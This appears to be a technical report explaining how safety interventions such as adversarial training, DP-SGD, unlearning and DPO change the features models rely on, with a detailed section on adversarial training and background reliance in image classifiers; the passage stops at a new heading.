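# How Safety Training Changes the Features AI Models Rely On

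## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

Developers try to make AI models safer in several ways. They train image classifiers on inputs altered to cause mistakes, add noise during training to protect the people whose records are in the data, remove hazardous knowledge from language models, and tune chatbots towards answers that people prefer. All of these interventions change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so they can also change which properties of an input the model uses to reach its output. Ordinary test scores may barely reflect this change. For instance, a bird classifier might come to depend less on the bird and more on the scenery behind it, but still get as many test photographs right.

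### Features and reliance

A feature is a property of the input that a model could use to reach its output, such as the background of a photograph, a word in a question or the length of an answer. Feature reliance is how much the output changes when someone alters one feature and holds the rest fixed. For a model $f$, an input $x$, and a copy $x'_j$ of that input in which only feature $j$ differs,

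$$R_j(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[d\big(f(x), f(x'_j)\big)\right],$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs (in the simplest case, 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 if it does not). A reliance shift is the difference in $R_j$ between a model that received an intervention and its baseline model. The baseline is either the same model before the intervention or one trained alike without it.

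The formula doesn't specify how to alter the feature, and the choice matters. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a second object below. It notes that blanking out the digit does not necessarily stop the network from relying on the top half, because an empty patch looks more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0.

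A neural network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and output. An internal feature is a direction or unit in these activations that stands for some property and can affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, includes both conditions in its definition. The activation must predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it.

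A core feature determines the correct answer wherever the model is used, while a spurious feature predicts it in the training data but may not elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a standard test dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes, the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. The background predicts the type of bird because 95% of the waterbirds and landbirds in the usual training set appear in front of matching scenery.

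It is harder to tell which features are spurious outside such artificial datasets. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), researchers at first told annotators that an attribute was spurious if removing it left the label unchanged, and the annotators marked "limbs" as spurious for dogs. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) considers a strict definition for text, under which a word is not spurious only if it is enough to determine the label in any context. Arguably no word meets this standard, so in practice one has to settle for a low degree of spuriousness. Training statistics don't settle which features are spurious either. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in one dataset of acted emotions, superficial visual cues carried about as much information about the label as facial expressions did.

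Whether a spurious feature hurts performance also depends on the model. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes digit images with a white patch in the left corner for even numbers and the right corner for odd ones. A network sensitive to location learned to use the patch and did badly when the patches were placed at random. A network that processes each piece of the image separately was unaffected.

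### Information that a model holds but does not use

Researchers often study activations by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict some property from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can read a property from a network even when that property is useless for the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe could still read tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large ordinary sample. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a similar comparison, accuracy fell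 from 82.5% to 61.4% when the vectors were randomly initialised instead.

A more direct test is to erase the information and see whether the model's output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing that information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%, though only part of that drop can be attributed to losing the part-of-speech information, since removing an equal number of random directions lowered accuracy to 56.5%. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in several places, or reach the answer by another path, so unchanged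 output after an erasure does not prove that the model wasn't using the information.

Newer models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. They broke the activations the probe reads into thousands of features, then removed some while the model answered true-or-false questions. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of answers when 16 were removed and 27% when 54 were. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On statements not used to rank the features, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%.

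The converse case, in which a model has learned a useful feature but barely uses it, matters more for safety interventions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched its bird. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst, was 38.4%. That subgroup was birds in front of the wrong scenery. When the same birds were shown against plain grey, the figure was 94%, nearly as high as for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise birds, but its decisions depended more on the background.

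*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a related result for group DRO, a training method that focuses on the worst-performing subgroup. Group DRO's gains came largely from weighting features better in the last layer, not from representing the core features better. A model's reliance on features can therefore change substantially while the information that probes can read from it stays the same, so someone who only ran probes before and after an intervention could miss the change.

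### Equal accuracy, different features

Test accuracy can also fail to show which feature a model relies on. The table below uses invented numbers for two bird classifiers. Classifier A relies on the bird and is wrong one time in ten, whatever the background. Classifier B relies only on the background.

| | Classifier A (bird) | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Test images where bird and background match (900) | 810 correct (90%) | 900 correct (100%) |
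| Test images where they do not match (100) | 90 correct (90%) | 0 correct (0%) |
| Whole test set (1,000) | 900 correct (90%) | 900 correct (90%) |
| New images, half matching and half not (1,000) | 900 correct (90%) | 500 correct (50%) |
| Answers that change when only the background changes | 0% | 100% |

If $p$ is the share of matching images, overall accuracy is $p \cdot a_{\text{match}} + (1-p) \cdot a_{\text{mismatch}}$. At $p = 0.9$, both classifiers are 90% accurate. At $p = 0.5$, A is still 90% accurate, but B falls to 50%, no better than chance. Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift, and the two classifiers differ in overall accuracy only when there is one.

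Suppose A is a baseline model and B is the same model after a safety intervention. A developer who compares their test scores sees 90% for both and concludes that nothing changed. Sorting the test images by background would reveal that B relies on backgrounds, but only if someone had thought to label them and the test set included images with mismatched backgrounds. Tests for reliance therefore find or construct inputs in which the cue points to the wrong label, as *UNMASK* (2026) does for text classifiers.

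The general form of this problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Its simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the duration of infection $D$. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. Many pairs of values therefore fit those counts equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

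Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Accuracy on the usual test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

They also measured reliance on gender in 100 versions of BERT, from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tuning runs each. The models rated how similar two sentences are, and the researchers checked, for many professions, whether they rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The models' ordinary performance scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3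 to 0.7.

In an underspecified problem, the training data do not determine which feature a model relies on. That depends instead on the seed, a detail of the optimiser or, quite possibly, a safety intervention. In the more familiar case, the data reward a spurious feature. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots, and training any model to fit those data well would have favoured the same feature.

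### Four interventions

Adversarial training is meant to make a model withstand inputs that an attacker has changed very slightly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem inside a problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner step searches a permitted set $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most, and the outer step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on that worst case. Relying on a feature that a small perturbation can flip raises this worst-case loss, so training pushes the model toward features that are hard to perturb within $S$, whether core or spurious.

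Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a trained model about a single record in its training data. The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, which *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) calls the workhorse of many privacy libraries. For each example $i$ in a batch $B$ it computes the gradient $g_i$, the direction in which that example would push the parameters, shortens it to a maximum length $C$, and adds random noise to the sum. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the full step, which combines to

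$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I),$$

with learning rate $\eta_t$ and noise level $\sigma$. Clipping caps the influence of any one example and the noise masks what remains. A feature that occurs in only a few examples may then never gather enough signal for the model to learn it, whereas a common one, spurious or not, adds up over thousands.

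Machine unlearning aims to remove selected knowledge, for example about weapons, and keep everything else. It works with a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give the usual two-part loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell(y^f \mid x^f; \theta)\big] + \alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell(y^r \mid x^r; \theta)\big].$$

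The weights $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ balance forgetting against retaining. In RMU, a widely used method, training pushes the activations on forget texts towards a random vector, the forget target $y^f$, while the retain term keeps activations on other texts near their old values. The loss does not mark which part of a forget text carries the dangerous knowledge, so individual words may become the cue for the new behaviour, including words that also occur in harmless questions.

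Preference fine-tuning moves a language model towards responses that people, or other models, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score preferred responses above rejected ones. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, skips the separate reward model:

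$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response to a prompt $x$, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model in training assigns probabilities $p_\theta$ and its frozen starting version assigns $p_0$, so $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made a response $y$. The symbol $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting version. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. A comparison doesn't record why a response won, so part of the reward can go to any trait that is more common among the winners, such as length or a confident tone.

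### Change, cause and harm

Pressure that could enter at these points may not change which features a given model relies on. Determining whether reliance changed requires comparing the model with a baseline on inputs that separate the features in question. Model diffing, which compares the internal features of two related models, can suggest where to look, but Barez and colleagues advise treating features that appear in only one of the models as hypotheses, because the method is prone to false positives.

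Showing that a safety intervention caused a change in feature reliance takes more evidence than measuring the change. A safety-trained model may differ from a separately trained baseline only because the two runs used different random seeds. The BERT models studied by D'Amour and colleagues differed widely in how much they relied on gender, though none had received a safety intervention. Attributing a difference to the intervention therefore requires several runs of each kind, or a theoretical argument that the training objective must produce it. Comparing a model with its own earlier version raises another problem, because any additional training, whether or not it targeted safety, might have had the same effect.

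Whether a change in reliance is harmful requires separate evidence and depends on where people use the model. Greater reliance on a spurious feature can even help. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found object classes in which spurious features corrected the mistakes of core ones, as well as 84 classes in which they seemed to cause errors. Many shifts are improvements or are intended. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their networks, on a small set of images where birds and backgrounds were unrelated, so that the networks would rely less on the background. Unlearning should likewise change how a model responds to questions about the removed subject, but it is a fault if words associated with that subject also make answers to unrelated questions worse.

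## Adversarial training and image backgrounds

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argued that the adversarial training objective itself can make a model rely more on spurious features. They derived this result for a simple linear model, then compared twenty adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. They concluded that the adversarially trained classifiers relied more on photo backgrounds and did worse when objects appeared in unfamiliar places.

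Until then, the usual view was that models are vulnerable to attack because they rely on spurious features, which an attacker can manipulate, and that adversarial training should therefore reduce this reliance. But the adversarial loss penalises features for being easy to perturb, not for being spurious. In the toy networks of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for example, adversarial training removed exactly the features that the researchers had made non-robust. If a background is harder to perturb than the object in front of it, adversarial training could lead a model to rely on the background instead of the object.

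### Why the size of the weights matters

Moayeri and colleagues consider a label $y$ that depends linearly on the input features $x$, plus some noise:

$$y = \theta^* \cdot x + w.$$

The features follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and the noise $w$ has variance $\sigma_w^2$. The true weights $\theta^*$ are non-zero only for the core features. The spurious features correlate with the core ones, but add no information about the label to what the core features already provide. A model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\theta \cdot x$. With unlimited data and ordinary squared loss, the best weights are $\theta^*$, so the spurious features get no weight. (The exception is a spurious feature that exactly duplicates the core ones, in which case other weights do equally well.)

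An attacker may now add a perturbation $\delta$ whose size is at most the budget $\epsilon$. There are several ways to measure that size. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length of $\delta$, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the changes to all the features, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm counts only the largest change. The adversarial loss is the average squared error after the worst permitted perturbation:

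$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \big(y - \theta \cdot (x+\delta)\big)^2\right].$$

Theorem 1 of the paper rewrites this loss without the inner maximum:

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

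Here $\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta - \theta^*)^T \Sigma\, (\theta - \theta^*) + \sigma_w^2$ is the model's ordinary squared error, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the dual norm of its weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) defines the dual norm as the largest value of $\theta \cdot \delta$ when $\delta$ has size at most 1. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are duals of each other.

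The dual norm enters the loss because a perturbation $\delta$ changes the prediction by $\theta \cdot \delta$, whatever the input. Within the budget, the attacker can move the prediction away from the label by up to $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, so the worst-case error on each example is $|y - \theta\cdot x| + \epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$. Squaring and averaging gives three terms: the ordinary squared error $\sigma_\theta^2$, the penalty $\epsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2$, and a cross term that contains the average absolute value of the ordinary error. Since that error is Gaussian, this average is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

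Adversarial training of a linear model amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) compares the $\ell_2$ version to ridge regression, which shrinks all weights smoothly, and the $\ell_\infty$ version to the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty is the same whether a weight belongs to a core feature or a spurious one, so training will shift some weight to a spurious feature if this lowers the norm enough to offset a slightly worse fit.

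### A worked example

Suppose there is one core feature, $x_1$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is $y = x_1$. In the training data, a spurious feature $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. The attacker's budget is 0.5. The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature, while (1/2, 1/2) use both features equally. Both fit the training data perfectly, so $\sigma_\theta = 0$ and the adversarial loss is $(0.5\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q)^2$.

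| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of the weights | Loss for (1, 0) | Loss for (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | Length of the weight vector | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $\ell_1$ | Largest weight | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sum of the weights' sizes | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With weights (1, 0), any attacker can move the prediction by 0.5 by using the whole budget on $x_1$, which gives a squared error of 0.25. With weights (1/2, 1/2), an $\ell_2$ attacker does best by splitting the budget equally, which moves each feature and the prediction by about 0.354. An $\ell_1$ attacker can move the prediction by only 0.25, because each unit of change has half the effect. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move both features by the full 0.5, so the second feature offers no protection.

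Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the evenly spread weights are the best of all weights here, including those that fit imperfectly. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* proves more generally that, below some threshold budget, adversarial training picks the perfect fit with the smallest norm. By Theorem 1, the threshold in this example is about 1.13 under $\ell_2$.

The scale of the spurious feature also matters. If $x_2 = 3x_1$, the weights (0, 1/3) fit perfectly, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker who moves $x_2$ by 0.5 changes the prediction by only a sixth. The loss is about 0.028, compared with 0.25 for the core-only weights, so $\ell_\infty$ training puts no weight on the core feature. If $x_2$ is instead three times smaller than $x_1$, $\ell_\infty$ training uses only the core feature, while $\ell_2$ training still gives the spurious feature some weight, with best weights of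 (0.9, 0.3).

The spread weights become inaccurate when the correlation breaks. In the unscaled case, if $x_2$ becomes independent noise with variance 1 after training, they predict $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ when the label is $x_1$. Their mean squared error is then $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$, even with no attacker, while the core-only weights still make no errors.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core features and three spurious ones that correlated with them imperfectly. They measured reliance on the spurious features as the share of the total squared weight that fell on them. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, this share rose with the attacker's budget. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it rose only when they scaled up the spurious features. With $\ell_1$ attacks and a large budget, it levelled off at the fraction of all features that were spurious, because a penalty on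 the largest weight pushes all the weights towards the same size. When they then added noise to break the correlation, models that could use every feature were consistently more vulnerable than models restricted to the core ones.

### Tests on twenty image classifiers

The image tests used publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained models with two ordinary networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. For each of these two architectures, five models were adversarially trained under $\ell_2$ and five under $\ell_\infty$, each with a different budget. Adversarial training had lowered standard accuracy considerably. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 56.1% ($\ell_2$) and 54.5% ($\ell_\infty$) for the versions trained with the largest budgets.

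Because a less accurate model does worse on almost any test, Moayeri and colleagues first measured accuracy on altered images as a fraction of standard accuracy. This fraction was about the same for all the models on ImageNet-C, where corruptions such as noise and blur degrade the object and the background alike. It was lower for the adversarially trained models on ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet and consists of photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes. The researchers took this as evidence that adversarially trained models are more sensitive specifically to changes that break spurious correlations.

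ObjectNet changes the appearance of objects as well as their backgrounds, because it shows them from unusual angles and in unusual positions. A later test dataset, *ImageNet-E* (2023), varied these properties separately in animal photographs. Rotating the animal lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 32 points for an adversarially trained one. Some of the deficit on ObjectNet may therefore come from difficulty with unfamiliar poses rather than reliance on backgrounds.

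The next test measured sensitivity to different parts of an image. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) had introduced relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), along with RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset with outlined objects. RFS is the drop in accuracy when noise is added to the object alone, minus the drop when noise is added to the background alone, normalised so that models with different tolerance for noise can be compared. A low RFS means that the model is relatively sensitive to the background. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) works the same way on Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the core regions of images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

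For the $\ell_2$ models, both measures fell as the training budget grew. For the $\ell_\infty$ models, RFS fell but RCS did not. Moayeri and colleagues suggested that this reflects the scale condition in their theory. With ten classes whose backgrounds differ greatly, an attacker needs a large perturbation to make one background look like another's. With 1,000 classes, some wrong class is more likely to have a similar background, so a small perturbation may be enough. They did not measure these scales, so this explanation is a conjecture. The tests also differed in that the RIVAL10 test required training a new last layer for each model, while the other used the models unchanged.

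ImageNet-9 tests the effect of backgrounds more directly. It groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another image of the same class in the MIXED-SAME version, and from a random image in MIXED-RAND. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. Both versions contain pasted objects, so any general difficulty with artificial images should largely cancel out, leaving the benefit that a model gets from a background typical of the class.

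Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models had a larger gap than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models did. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 9.7% of its MIXED-SAME value for the ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ budget.

A fall in accuracy is still an imperfect measure of how much a model relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of models that match images with text, found that most failures on one common background test came from confusing similar classes, not from the background. This is less of a problem with ImageNet-9 because its classes are broad, so a model that mistakes one breed of dog for another still gets the right answer.

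The last comparison used Waterbirds, which combines birds from the Caltech Birds dataset with landscapes from the SUN Places dataset. Unlike the training set, the test set is evenly split between matching and mismatched backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's internal features fixed and trained only a new last layer to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The accuracy gap between matching and mismatched images was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten $\ell_2$ models and 60% of the $\ell_\infty$ models.

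The networks were adversarially trained on ImageNet, not on Waterbirds, and only the last layer could learn the link between birds and backgrounds. The test therefore suggests that the features left by adversarial training made backgrounds easier to use, birds harder to recognise, or both. Unlike the linear model, it doesn't show an adversarial objective making a model rely on a spurious feature in its own training data.

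The evidence that $\ell_2$ training widens the gaps is fairly strong. The gaps grew almost steadily with the budget on both ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, and five further architectures, each tested with one $\ell_2$ budget, also had wider gaps. The tests used only one model for each combination of architecture, norm and budget, so they can't show how much the gaps vary with the random seed. All the models of one architecture were also compared with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline could have distorted every comparison. But a baseline with an unusually small gap would have made the $\ell_\infty$ models look worse too, and only about half of them did.

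The results for $\ell_\infty$ are much weaker. Roughly half the models trained with $\ell_\infty$ had larger gaps than their baseline, which is about what one would expect if the training had no effect on reliance. In additional tests on a wider version of ResNet-50, some of the gaps under $\ell_\infty$ were smaller than the baseline's.

### A spurious cue that withstands attacks

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse effect, whether a spurious feature could make an ordinary model harder to attack. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They made most images from the first five classes slightly redder and most from the other five slightly greener, and gave a minority the opposite tint. They trained networks without adversarial perturbations, varying how reliably the tint indicated the group of classes, and then attacked them on test images with the same correlation.

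The networks were more accurate on clean images when the cue was more reliable, and this advantage was up to four times as large under attack. Changes in brightness worked the same way as changes in colour.

This fits the linear model's account of scale. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget used to train the ImageNet models. An attacker limited to that budget could not remove the tint, but might more easily disturb the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. However, the networks were more robust only while the correlation between tint and class held. A model that uses tint to narrow down the class will be misled whenever an image has the wrong tint, even without an attacker.

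The researchers repeated the test with natural backgrounds. They took networks that were already robust, trained each one further on either MIXED-SAME or MIXED-RAND, and attacked it on the same version. The informative backgrounds in MIXED-SAME raised accuracy on clean images in every case, and raised accuracy under attack even more in nearly every case. A developer who measures robustness only on data like the training set could therefore see reliance on backgrounds as an improvement.

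### Later tests with edited backgrounds

Newer datasets use image generators to replace the background while leaving the object in place. *ImageNet-E* did this for 4,352 animal photographs and tested adversarially trained networks from the same public collection. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) generated backgrounds from text prompts. Some prompts were automatic captions of the original photograph, so the new scene resembled the old one. Others asked for vivid colours.

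The table shows how accuracy changed for ResNet-50 models, with the loss as a percentage of the original accuracy in brackets. The first three rows come from *ImageNet-E*. The last two come from Malik and colleagues and show their models with the second-largest of four training budgets.

| New background | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 92.7% to 85.4% (8%) | 82.0% to 77.2% (6%) |
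| More complex | 92.7% to 79.3% (14%) | 82.0% to 68.3% (17%) |
| From a random ImageNet image | 92.7% to 79.4% (14%) | 82.0% to 66.7% (19%) |
| Matching the original caption | 98.5% to 93.9% (5%) | $\ell_\infty$: 83.2% to 79.0% (5%); $\ell_2$: 80.9% to 73.7% (9%) |
| Vivid colours | 98.5% to 88.2% (10%) | $\ell_\infty$: 83.2% to 53.2% (36%); $\ell_2$: 80.9% to 44.4% (45%) |

Random backgrounds, the change most like the one in ImageNet-9, again hurt the adversarially trained model more, while simpler backgrounds hurt it less. Whether adversarial training raises or lowers reliance on the background therefore depends on how one alters the background.

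The very large losses with vivid colours are harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues selected photographs that a group of ordinary networks, including a ResNet-50, usually classified correctly, which favours the ordinary model. They also reported results for the most damaging of several colour prompts. Vivid backgrounds are strange for almost any object, so a model may fail because the whole image is unlike its training data, even if it never learned to associate particular backgrounds with particular classes. The models' outputs clearly depend on the background in these images, but this may not be the dependence on class-typical scenery that ImageNet-9 measures.

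### When perturbations reduce reliance

In Moayeri and colleagues' linear model, ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them or leave it unchanged. Real classifiers rely on backgrounds even before adversarial training. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a model that allows for this reliance and found conditions under which $\ell_\infty$ perturbations help.

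Their model has a label of +1 or −1, one core feature and one spurious feature. The values of each feature form two clusters, spread randomly around their centres. The core feature always falls in the cluster that matches the label, while the spurious feature does so with probability $\zeta$, so it is useless at $\zeta = 0.5$ and highly predictive at $\zeta = 0.95$. A feature is easier to classify when it has higher separability, $m_n = \mu_n^T \Sigma_n^{-1} \mu_n$, which measures how far the cluster centres $\pm\mu_n$ are from zero relative to the spread. Because the core clusters overlap, the core feature alone cannot give perfect accuracy, and even an ordinary classifier gains from using the spurious one.

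Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change with the model at every step, so Wang and colleagues study a two-stage proxy instead. They first fit a linear classifier to clean data and perturb each training example once, in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. They then fit a second classifier to the perturbed data and compare the accuracy of the two on clean test data in which the spurious feature is uninformative.

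Their Theorem 6 gives the relative weight $c$ of the spurious feature in the second classifier:

$$c = \tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta} - \phi(c)\right).$$

The first term grows as the spurious correlation gets stronger. The correction $\phi(c)$ depends on the separability of both features and on the direction and size of the perturbation. When the perturbation is zero, the equation gives the ordinary classifier.

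When the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations could lower accuracy on the balanced test data. When the correlation was moderate, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improved accuracy across a broad range of separabilities. They could also improve it when the correlation was very strong, if the core feature was easier to separate. The $\ell_2$ perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy.

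A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can reduce or increase a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. The perturbations move every feature by the same amount towards the wrong side. Let both features have cluster centres at ±2, and let $\zeta = 0.7$. The core feature's average signal in favour of the correct label is 2, but the spurious feature's is only $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$. A perturbation of 0.2 removes 10% of the core signal and 25% of the spurious one, so a least-squares classifier fitted to the perturbed data relies relatively less on the spurious feature. If instead $\zeta = 0.95$, with core centres at ±1 and spurious centres at ±3, the average signals are 1 and 2.7. The same perturbation then removes 20% of the core signal but only 7% of the spurious one, so the classifier relies relatively more on the spurious feature.

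The proxy leaves out how the attacker in real adversarial training responds whenever the model moves its weight to another feature. Wang and colleagues checked this by also running standard adversarial training and found a similar pattern, but they used only linear classifiers and two-dimensional synthetic data. Their theoretical results also assume a very small perturbation of 0.01, with cluster centres between 0.5 and 3 from zero. They did not test photographs, partly because the separability of a bird or a background is hard to measure. They measured balanced accuracy, which reflects reliance on the spurious feature but can also change when a model uses the core feature less well.

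These results do not overturn the earlier ones for $\ell_2$ training, but they make the mixed results of the $\ell_\infty$ image tests less surprising. Moayeri and colleagues had acknowledged that their theory could explain why $\ell_\infty$ training might lead a model to ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would make the model rely on that feature less than an ordinary model does.

### How far the linear theory explains the image results

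The linear theory correctly predicts the broad pattern in the image tests, where the effect is stronger under $\ell_2$ than under $\ell_\infty$ and grows with the budget. The theory can also plausibly be extended to neural networks, because for a very small perturbation, a network behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels. Spreading this gradient over many pixels weakens an $\ell_2$ attacker but not an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, and backgrounds often cover many pixels.

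However, the extension has a serious gap because the theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs with separate weights, an assumption Moayeri and colleagues list as a limitation. In a photograph, the bird and the lake occupy different pixels, but a network processes both with the same filters. A filter that detects blue responds to blue feathers as well as water. The network therefore cannot simply move weight from one to the other, and making it less sensitive to small perturbations of the bird may also affect how it processes the lake. Colour can also be a core feature for one class and a spurious one for another. The theory also assumes unlimited data, whereas real networks learn from a finite training set.

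The similarity of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training to the lasso suggests that a few features should end up with most of the weight. Duan, Chen and colleagues reported something like this in *Inequality phenomenon in $l_{\infty}$-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* (2023), where a few features dominated the predictions of trained networks. They could easily fool these networks by covering those features or adding noise to them. But the linear theory predicts which features will dominate only if their scales are known, and nobody has measured these for the objects and backgrounds in ImageNet.

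Another possible explanation is that adversarial training, which changes how networks use texture and fine detail, makes objects harder to recognise. A network that has lost some of the cues for telling birds apart would depend more on the background even if spreading its weights brought no protection. This could produce larger gaps on both ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, and existing tests do not distinguish it from the mechanism in Theorem 1. An experiment could distinguish them by adding spurious cues of known size to photographs and training several networks under each norm. If the linear theory is right, reliance on the cue under $\ell_\infty$ should increase sharply once the cue becomes harder to perturb than the object, while under $\ell_2$ networks should rely somewhat on even a weak cue.

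## Adversarial training, texture, shape and frequency

Adversarial training also changes how image classifiers use texture, outlines and fine detail. Much of this shift is intended, because ordinary classifiers partly rely on faint patterns that an attacker can reverse without visibly altering the image. Adversarial training discourages classifiers from using these patterns, so they must rely more on other features, which can cause new errors.

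### Fragile patterns that predict the label

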